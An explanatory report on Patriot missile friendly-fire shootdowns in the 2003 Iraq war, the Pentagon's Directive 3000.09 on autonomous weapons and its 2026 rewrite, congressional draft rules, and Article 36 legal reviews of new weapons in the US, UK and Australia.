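Robert Riggs, a television reporter traveling with the battery, told CBS News that Patriot screens had been showing missiles that did not exist. He saw a Raytheon representative run into one command post and shout at the operators not to shoot. The Army later confirmed that Patriot units at various sites had seen false missile tracks.

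### The F/A-18, 2 April

UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns. By then, commanders wanted a second check before any launch because of the loss of the Tornado. Units kept their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

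On 2 April, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference with the radar caused the system to report a ballistic missile that was not there. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but he did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, the newest type, which uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight and destroys a target by hitting it. The seeker found White's F/A-18, which was returning to its carrier.

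An operator who sees the symbol for a ballistic missile has only seconds to override the machine, according to CBS News. White saw the missiles coming and turned. Navy officials told his father that it was probably over within four seconds.

US Central Command, which ran the war, published a different account. Its investigators found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The published summary appeared more than 20 months after the shootdown and, as NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* noted, gave no reason for the misidentification. In this account, the batteries misclassified a real aircraft, while in Hawley's the original track was false. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, supports Hawley on this point, explaining that Patriot radars operating close together and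 following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### What earlier tests had shown

Philip Coyle, DOT&E's director from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News about tests in which crews tracked real aircraft but fired only simulated missiles, and said they would have shot down friendly planes if the missiles had been real. A 1996 Pentagon report found "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s, using the military's term for killing one's own side. The military also confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, including a case in which a Patriot would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s. A military spokesperson told Boese,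 in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, that Patriots had targeted friendly aircraft twice in March 2000 and again in April 2002, less than a year before the war.

*Machine Failing* cites the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational testing had revealed the risk of the Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that later killed the Tornado's crew. The Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operators' training.

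The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4, a friend-or-foe identification system, had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust repair. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, transponders had jammed in earlier tests and exercises when too many queries reached them at once.

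In a 2007 study, Hawley reviewed two decades of work on MANPRINT, the Army's program for fitting weapons to their users. The Army had assumed that operators would compensate for known classification errors, but nobody had tested whether they could. Hawley concluded that Raytheon, the Army's developers and users, the testers, and specialists in his own field had all overlooked or played down the problem.

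He has some stake in this history because he wrote an unpublished paper in 1992 warning against reliance on the automatic mode, and the officials he spoke to did not act on it. But one of the Army's lead technical investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq.

### Why the fault remained

Schedule and budget pressure probably contributed. According to Hawley, program offices focus mainly on schedule and funding and leave most evaluation until just before a milestone review, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything. But his clearest evidence of pressure comes from a software test after the war, so similar pressure before 2003 is plausible but unproven.

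A deadline does not readily explain why the fault remained through a decade of upgrades, though it can explain why one upgrade reached the field with a known fault. Money was not short overall either, since the Pentagon spent $3 billion after 1991 on improving the Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles. Coyle told CBS News that preventing friendly fire had received less money and lower priority than hitting a target. His account suggests that the cause was more a choice about what to improve than a lack of time or money.

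In the PAC-3's initial operational test, only one simulator was available to feed artificial targets to Patriot equipment, so testers could examine only one battery at a time, according to DOT&E's *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*. If ghost tracks came from several radars working close together, this part of the test could not have revealed them.

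Iraq also had more friendly aircraft than the test range. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of roughly 4,500 to one. If the computer had misclassified one friendly flight in 4,500, it would have produced about as many false alarms as there were real missiles. By the arithmetic in the first section, testers would need about 13,500 flights without an error to show that the error rate was below one in 4,500.

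But the military did hold exercises with many aircraft, and these exposed errors often enough to show the danger. The design of the tests can help explain why the Army was unprepared for the ghost track on 2 April, but it does not explain the Tornado shooting well, because testers had already found the error involved.

The Army's culture of trusting automation has the most direct evidence behind it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on an automated system more than its performance justifies. The British board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Army's own investigators criticized a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and training that consisted of rote drills.

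Hawley traces this confidence to the 1991 Gulf War, when the Patriot seemed to have stopped nearly every Iraqi Scud missile it fired at. The Army first claimed 45 successes out of 47 and later reduced the number to 24. According to Boese, GAO found in 1992 that the strongest evidence supported only about 9 percent of the reported intercepts. Meanwhile, the Army assigned less experienced crews to the Patriot and gave them less training.

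Even a good crew would have found the job hard. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A Raytheon vice president told the Los Angeles Times that in heavy fighting two operators had the same display and worked together to confirm targets. Working in pairs can catch one operator's mistake, but if the display shows the wrong symbol, neither operator has an independent way to check it.

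Trusting the machine also made military sense, because people cannot control every engagement during a heavy missile attack. The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a substantial success, with eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But it criticized the system's largely automatic operation as unsuited to a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

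Trust in automation explains the Patriot crew's decision to fire on the Tornado well, although a more skeptical crew would still have had little information to check the symbol on its display against. It explains the F/A-18 shooting less well, because by then commanders distrusted automatic fire enough to put their launchers on standby. The precaution failed because, in automatic mode, an order to ready the launchers had the same effect as an order to fire. This was a failure of design as well as training, since automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene.

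### What contractor incentives can explain

*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on Raytheon and on the way the Army bought software. In 1985, Raytheon won a contract to modernize the Patriot's software. It followed the waterfall model, in which requirements, design, construction and testing happen in a fixed order, so soldiers first try the product when it is nearly finished and expensive to change. *Machine Failing* argues that established contractors have little incentive to give up this model because they might lose work to competitors under a more flexible one. This general argument about the industry does not show that Raytheon resisted repairing the Patriot.

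An earlier failure shows that the Patriot's developers misjudged how crews would use it. In 1991 a timing error in Raytheon's software left a Patriot unable to stop a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Technical specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer long enough between restarts for the error to matter.

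Incentives may explain why Raytheon did not correct the classification fault on its own initiative. Contractors are paid to meet the buyer's requirements, and the Army's priority was hitting missiles. Those incentives do not explain why the Army, which knew of the fault, did not insist on a repair. The *Boyle* rule's duty to warn addresses the fear that a firm will hide a danger from the government, but military tests had already exposed this one. In their published summaries, the British board and the Defense Science Board did not accuse Raytheon of withholding test results or discuss its contracts.

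Part of the problem also lay outside Raytheon's product. The transponder that failed on 23 March was in a British aircraft, and the Defense Science Board did not blame Raytheon for the friend-or-foe technology, although *Machine Failing* describes it as the company's. Identification depends on equipment in the aircraft and ground units of several services and countries, which may be why no single program office made sure that it worked.

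### Repairs and later tests

After White's death, the Air Force, which controls when Patriot units may fire, barred them from shooting even in self-defense. No Patriot fired again during the war. The Air Force still controlled when the units could fire when Hawley wrote in 2017, although a ballistic missile may arrive before a unit gets permission to shoot. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended a friend-or-foe check after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure.

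The Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement. It also revised the software and training. A new package called Post-Deployment Build 6 was meant to correct many of the faults found in Iraq, and the Army trained a unit to test it between late 2005 and the summer of 2006. The Army also used the test to try out a larger command post, because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage an air battle.

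Hawley reported that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Poorly prepared crews made the results hard to interpret, and planners rewrote parts of the test to work around the crews' weaknesses. Hawley's team then came under "enormous pressure" to support the software's release on the promise that it would be fixed later. Those requesting the release mostly ignored the problems with operators' performance and training.

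Army rules made it easier to leave training weaknesses uncorrected than equipment faults. Before the Army would release a system, its program manager had to produce a plan for correcting equipment faults, and the Army's independent evaluator checked progress. The evaluator could tell the training commands about a weakness, but judged that it had no authority to require them to correct it.

After the war, DOT&E asked for one or two more simulators and for Patriot tests in exercises with many kinds of aircraft. It repeated both requests a year later in *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, and added that the simulators should present friendly aircraft as well as targets. All five flight tests it described for that year were attempts to intercept missiles.

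Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that units could now buy better training equipment but that the Army had done little to change how it taught crews to use the Patriot. He quoted DOT&E's director as concluding from the latest user test that the system demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

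## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, 2012–2026

In November 2012, nine years after the Patriot shootings, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, a policy meant to make such accidents less likely. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, signed a longer version in January 2023. Both were written to reduce "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack.

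The directive requires testing of every weapon it covers but does not ban any type of weapon. Some weapons also need the approval of three top officials before development and again before fielding. The directive is an internal order, so it affects contractors only through what the Pentagon asks of them, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered a rewrite within 90 days.

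### Which weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies a weapon by what its operator decides, regardless of how advanced its software is. A weapon that selects and engages targets on its own is autonomous even if an operator can watch and stop it, in which case the directive calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator, time the shot and steer the weapon.

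An operator who sends a weapon against a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a specific target group. A model of tank is not a specific target group, so if the operator tells the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model, the software selects the targets.

Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive classes them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. Because the classification depends on the crew's tactics as well as the software, testing the missile alone cannot confirm it.

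The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, or munitions that are unguided or manually guided. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, an exclusion that has become more important as armed forces use AI to find and rank targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that most of the autonomy may in future lie in networks of such systems rather than in any single weapon. Under the directive, an operator who accepts a program's suggestion has selected the target, even with only seconds to check it. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado was in a similar position.

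Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that the targets are objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the field, again only against objects;
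- weapons that use nonlethal, nonkinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The second exemption covers automatic ship defenses against missiles. A Patriot battery guarding an air base would appear to fit it too, even in automatic mode. There are good reasons for the exemption, since these weapons are familiar and people are too slow to control each shot. But the Patriot was also familiar in 2003, so familiarity is weak evidence that a weapon doesn't need a review.

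### A loitering munition and the flowchart

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Israel's Harpy has hunted enemy radars this way since the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

If a company offers the US Army a munition that can fly for 40 minutes and recognize armored vehicles with a camera, officials can use a flowchart in the 2023 directive to decide whether it needs senior review. The questions are whether the weapon fits any of the four exemptions and whether an earlier approval already covers it. If any answer is "yes", the munition goes through the ordinary purchasing process. Otherwise, it goes to the senior officials.

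In the simplest version, an operator watches the video and marks one tank, and the munition follows that tank even if the radio link fails. This is a semi-autonomous weapon, so it needs no senior review.

In a second version, the operator draws a box on a map and the munition attacks any tank of a certain model that it finds there. The operator has not selected an individual target or a specific group of targets. The munition needs both approvals because it is made for attack, which rules out the two defensive exemptions, and carries a warhead, which rules out the nonlethal one.

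Suppose a reconnaissance drone sees a formation of six tanks and the operator sends munitions against it. The munitions arrive 20 minutes later, after the tanks have scattered to find cover. Just Security discusses a nearly identical case and finds it unclear whether the munitions may search for the tanks one by one, a question the directive does not settle. If the software cannot tell the original six from other tanks, the munitions are in practice searching for a type of target. Testers could measure this by adding other tanks to the trial and counting how often the munitions attack them.

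The company might also sell a munition with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes to a buyer that plans to use only the semi-autonomous one. The main text of the directive requires review of weapons that have both kinds of mode. But its exemption depends on how the weapon is intended to function, and the question in the flowchart is whether it is "only intended to be used" semi-autonomously. A program office could argue that a mode it has switched off does not count. If the mode were later switched on, the munition would need senior review as a modified weapon, and commanders could not use it that way without approval.

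According to Just Security, the American weapons company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop" who can step in, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

In practice, the program office will probably be the first to judge whether a weapon needs senior review, and a review would delay the office's schedule. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise on the question, but only when a service or agency asks. The directive also calls for the department to document each claim of exemption before development and again before fielding. This leaves a record for auditors, but the three senior officials need not see it.

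### What the directive requires of testing

Section 3 of the directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing of both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, so a program that classifies its weapon as semi-autonomous avoids the senior review but must still test the weapon. The requirement applies whichever purchasing route the program uses and whether or not DOT&E oversees it. A middle-tier prototype must therefore be tested even though the law on full production may not cover it.

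Tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must also look for emergent behavior, which nobody designed and which appears when parts of a system interact with each other or their surroundings. If the weapon uses AI, they must also test whether the AI is robust and whether engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

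The directive sets no number of trials and no maximum failure rate. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Under the directive, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself gives none. A program could claim to have met the standard after 30 faultless trials or after 3,000.

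Independent checks also cover fewer programs than the testing requirement does. Where DOT&E does not oversee a program, the service that wants the weapon decides whether its testing was rigorous enough.

The rules for software updates use the engineering terms "operating state" and "state transition matrix". An operating state is a condition the system can be in, and a state transition matrix lists which states can lead to which others. The imagined munition might have states called *cruise*, *search*, *attack*, *lost link* and *abort*. At first, *lost link* always leads to *abort*. An update then allows *lost link* to lead to *search*. The update adds no new state and changes perhaps a few lines of code, but it lets the munition search for targets after losing contact with its operator.

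After a weapon's first operational test, the service must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. Its tests must also identify new operating states and other relevant changes in the weapon. For a change like the one in the example, DOT&E may order a new operational test of the whole weapon. DOT&E directs much of the retesting, so the retesting works only if that office learns of the change and has the staff to assess it.

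### Who approves a weapon, and who can waive the approval

The first senior review takes place before formal development. For major programs it happens at Milestone B, the review that starts full-scale development, and for others it happens after the preliminary design review. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps each attack within a set time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that a test plan exists and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

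The second review comes before fielding, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the research official's place in it. The officials must verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions and that its operators are adequately trained. They also check that there is a system to monitor the weapon in service and that a legal review has been completed. Leaving a prototype with troops for operational use counts as fielding, but taking one to an exercise does not.

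DOT&E belongs to the working group that advises the senior officials, but the directive does not require its approval. Two of the four officials who can sign are responsible for developing or buying weapons. This is a milder form of the arrangement that led Congress to create DOT&E, although the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must also agree.

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The testing duties in Section 3 still apply under a waiver, but without the review, officials outside the program do not have to verify that the testing took place.

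### How the 2012 and 2023 versions differ

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, told Inside Defense that it was "not a major policy change". That fairly describes the general approach, but several details changed for the people who test weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) contains the older rules.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
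| Officials who approve | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy; Vice Chairman; the research official before development and the acquisition official before fielding |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those on bases and crewed platforms | Also networked defenses, and weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
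| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its radio link | Design must prevent it from attacking targets that no operator has selected | No separate rule |
| Software changes after the first operational test | Regression test required | Best available methods, with some further tests as DOT&E directs |
| Waiver | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception |
| Help for program offices | None | Flowchart and working group |

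A regression test repeats earlier tests on changed software to see whether anything that used to work has broken. The 2012 version of the directive explicitly required one. The replacement wording, "best-available" means and methods, allows better techniques but makes it harder to show that a program did not meet the requirement.

The rule on lost radio links mattered for a similar reason. A munition that picks its own targets after losing contact is autonomous by definition, so the Pentagon may have thought the rule unnecessary when it wrote the 2023 version. But the rule described a specific failure that testers could check for by cutting the link and watching what the weapon did. Under the new version, testers have to infer the need for that trial from broader language about lost communications and unintended engagements.

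The change to the waiver has less effect than it appears to, because the directive and other Pentagon policies separately require the services to carry out legal reviews.

### Whether the directive requires a human in the loop

People who work on these weapons often describe human control by where a person stands relative to a "loop", the steps from finding a target to firing at it. A person "in the loop" selects the targets, one "on the loop" can watch the weapon and stop it, and one "out of the loop" does neither.

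Officials have repeatedly claimed that the directive requires a person in the loop. Colonel Marc Pelini, who ran requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said in 2021 that policy required someone "to authorize the engagement". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, called him "simply wrong". A Defense Department official made much the same claim in 2026, telling the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

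The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a person can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The person need not approve each shot. A commander who sends the imagined munition into a box on the map may have exercised enough judgment if he or she knows what is in the box and how the munition behaves. The US government wrote in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and even between functions of one weapon.

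The official's claim is also historically wrong, because Patriot crews used the automatic mode in Iraq. It may be more accurate for current attack weapons. Just Security found no reports that the United States had authorized a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, but it also found no official denial.

The error affects testing because a person who approves every attack is a safeguard against faulty software. If members of Congress believe the directive guarantees that safeguard, they have less reason to ask how often the software is wrong.

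### How often the Pentagon has used the review

In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. In 2023 it declined to say which weapons, if any, had been through it.

One explanation for the first seven years is that the directive deterred program offices from seeking autonomous weapons, so they chose designs that kept an operator in charge of selecting targets. Pelini's mistake supports this to some extent. If the officer who wrote requirements for counter-drone weapons thought the policy ruled out autonomous engagement, he was unlikely to ask industry for it. But a deterrent based on a misunderstanding would weaken as the Pentagon corrected it. Few offices may have wanted autonomous weapons anyway, or the exemptions may have covered the ones they had.

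Others read the 2023 version as permission to develop autonomous weapons. Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "lays out requirements" for these weapons. Outside experts told Breaking Defense that the revision added a flowchart and a working group without major new limits. A program manager who knows which questions to answer and whom to ask may be more willing to propose an autonomous weapon. Knowing the requirements could also improve testing, since a manager who expects a review can plan from the start to collect the evidence it requires.

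Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for an international ban, called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Critics can point to several loopholes in the text, including a waiver for "urgent" cases that does not define "urgent", wider defensive exemptions and a standard of judgment with no fixed minimum. A person can object to these loopholes without supporting a ban, although a policy that governs such weapons was never likely to satisfy a group that wants to prohibit them.

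These readings are hard to test without knowing how many weapons the officials have reviewed, refused or exempted. Public evidence about compliance comes mostly from related rules. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described an October GAO audit in which officials said that AI projects, including weapons and target recognition, did not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's responsible AI strategy, so the audit is a reason to doubt that the directive's requirements are always met, but it did not measure compliance with the senior review.

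### What waivers and secrecy do to the reasons to test

Congress now requires three kinds of notice. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and report annually, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the newest rule, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the Secretary of Defense must also notify the committees within 30 days of a waiver, describing the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected length. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The same law added legal reviews to the annual report.

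The senior review gives a program office a reason to test, because the office will need evidence to show the officials. The prospect of a waiver weakens that reason, most of all where the review is already lax. In an invented example, a realistic test takes four months, and an office that skips it will fail the review and lose twelve months unless it gets a waiver. If the chance of a waiver is *w*, skipping the test causes an average delay of 12 × (1 − *w*) months, so it saves time only if *w* is above two-thirds. A rare waiver would have little effect on such an office. But if the officials would approve weak evidence half the time, the average delay falls to 6 × (1 − *w*) months, and skipping the test saves time once *w* is above one-third.

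The example leaves out the duty to test under Section 3, which a waiver does not remove, and the case for a waiver in a real emergency. If soldiers are dying because they lack a weapon, delaying it four months for testing also leads to deaths.

Secrecy about reviews gives a company with a reliable weapon less reason to welcome a demanding one, because the company may be unable to advertise its approval. It also prevents other companies from learning what evidence was sufficient. The Pentagon has a legitimate reason to hide test results that would help an enemy fool a weapon, but it is less clear why it must hide the number of reviews.

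The notice rule discourages waiver requests, because the department must defend each waiver to the committees that control its budget. The rule does not require notice when a program office classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous, so an office in a hurry has a new reason to prefer that label to a waiver. An office also has a reason to play down software updates, because an approved weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, targets or conditions of use "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. These are inferences from the rules, and no published audit shows that an office has chosen a label or played down an update to avoid review.

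### The order to rewrite the directive

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on June 5, 2026. It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update the directive, which the department must then review every year. The memorandum also set rules for AI suppliers.

The order directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also calls for "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which could supply some of the detail that Section 3 lacks. Annual revision would help the rules keep up with the technology, but it could also give a company a reason to wait for an easier rule before paying for a difficult test.

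Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the speed. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on June 12, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians, and whether enemies might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into attacking the wrong people. He also asked whether allies knew of autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff working on civilian harm. He asked for answers by June 26 and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter, though the deadline had probably not yet passed. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliable weapons, but thought it would be useful for Congress to write the role of human judgment into law.

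The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it. The law would require it to tell the defense committees about a change, but not the public.

### The Senate's draft rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027, which it finished on June 10. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. In the draft, the committee supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

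It would write the senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish the review by rewriting an internal order. It would also set testing criteria and make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. That would give the testing office a stronger role than its current seat in a working group, but the administration's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

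The draft goes further than the directive on human control. It would require weapons to let an operator supervise them and intervene in or end an attack, with a fail-safe that enables manual control. Read literally, this would rule out a munition that searches for targets beyond the range of any radio link, which the directive allows if the senior officials approve. The draft would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets. Testers could use these records to check whether the software chose the right target for the wrong reason, which they cannot learn from a trial that shows only a hit or a miss.

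A new incident repository would collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are more common than accidents and can expose a rare fault before anyone dies. The repository would also make it more likely that a fault undiscovered in testing would later be traced to the program that missed it. Its value would depend on units and program offices reporting honestly, and on someone having the power to require repairs, since the Patriot's fault was known but not corrected.

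Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's was still the committee's text. Both chambers had to agree on a single bill before any of the draft's rules could become law.

The Pentagon was also preparing a new buyer for these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its planners want purchasing powers like those of a military service, and wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The 2023 directive makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for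 designing and testing weapons. Other combatant commands are responsible only for how they use weapons, so a rewrite of the directive would need to make the new command responsible for testing what it buys.

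## Legal reviews of new weapons in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia

Even if a waiver under Directive 3000.09 exempts an autonomous weapon from the Pentagon's senior review, the weapon still needs a legal review, in which government lawyers check whether armed forces could use it lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires every state that has joined the protocol, including the United Kingdom and Australia, to conduct this review. The United States has not joined, but Pentagon policy has required legal reviews since 1974.

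Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state may decide who makes this judgment and on what evidence. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts more than 170 parties to the protocol. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, knew of fewer than 20 states with a formal review procedure.

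### What the lawyers ask

Lawyers first look for a specific ban or restriction, such as those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. If none applies, they turn to general rules. One forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injury beyond what the military purpose requires. Another forbids indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that users cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit. The lawyers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

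A rifle easily passes the test that rules out indiscriminate weapons because it hits roughly where the soldier points it. The soldier and the commander must then follow the targeting rules, which require them to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. Reviewers have traditionally left it to the people in the field to apply these rules.

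In *A Functional Approach* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, the Australian military lawyer Colonel Damian Copeland explains why that division of labor fails for autonomous weapons. Software that selects the target does part of the work that the targeting rules assign to people. Copeland argues that reviewers must therefore ask whether the software can do that work lawfully where commanders expect to use it. To answer, they need to know how often the software mistakes civilian objects for targets, and how terrain, weather and enemy tactics change that rate.

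*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, already listed the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including failure rates, among the facts a reviewer should examine. Buchan warns that good test results can mislead when the weapon uses AI. If developers cannot explain why the software tells soldiers from civilians so well, he writes, its success "may be more luck than judgement". The software may also behave differently in surroundings missing from its training data, or keep learning after the test. An enemy might alter a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military vehicle.

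The Pentagon has traditionally asked a narrower question. SIPRI (2017) reported that Pentagon lawyers check whether a weapon is "inherently indiscriminate" and generally do not treat targeting issues as decisive, because these depend on the facts of each operation. A target recognition system that confuses tractors with tanks could pass, since an army could still use it lawfully in an empty desert. A reviewer following Copeland's approach would also ask about its use on farmland, and would need test results from farmland to answer. The amount of testing required may therefore depend more on which question the lawyers ask than on whether their country has joined the protocol.

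### How the three countries conduct reviews

SIPRI's 2017 survey covered nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The table combines the survey with later rules and guides, though much of the British column still describes practice in 2017.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Pentagon policy | Article 36, since ratification in 1998 | Article 36 |
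| Reviewers | Authorized lawyers in each service | Military lawyers from all three services, in one office | Military legal officers |
| Timing | Each service can choose the stage, but must finish before fielding | From the early concept onward, with a fast track for urgent needs | Legal advice at every formal decision point, and a review before the weapon enters service |
| Published material | Policies and service regulations | A short account of the process | A detailed guide for reviewers |
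| Change that requires a new review | In the Army, a substantial change to intended use or anticipated effects | Any change in use or capability | A material modification, with plans to monitor autonomous weapons in service |

The Pentagon has no single procedure for legal reviews of new weapons. In the Army, one headquarters office, the National Security Law Division, conducts them on behalf of the service's top lawyer. The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) covers off-the-shelf purchases and rapid fielding, so the review can apply even to a weapon that skips many of the usual purchasing steps.

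In 2017 the US Navy's and Air Force's definitions of a weapon left out the ships and aircraft that launch one. That makes sense for a crewed jet, whose pilot chooses the target. But a pilotless aircraft may carry the software that chooses its targets, and lawyers who looked only at its missile would miss that software. Directive 3000.09 reduces this risk by calling for legal reviews of autonomous weapons specifically. Buchan would count radars, sensors and software as part of a weapon system whenever they are critical to an attack.

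Programs that only suggest targets to people are harder to classify. Buchan argues that they are "means" of warfare, which Article 36 covers. His examples include Lavender, an Israeli system that marks suspected militants as possible targets for analysts to check. US policy requires reviews of weapons and weapon systems but not of means of warfare more generally, so the United States might not have to review such a program even though the United Kingdom and Australia would.

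In Britain, the experts whom the lawyers consulted must confirm the facts in the lawyers' formal written advice before it is given. A second lawyer then checks the advice. A review can last as long as the weapon's development. Britain also reviews weapons already in service with an ally, according to a 2016 Ministry of Defence summary that Buchan quotes.

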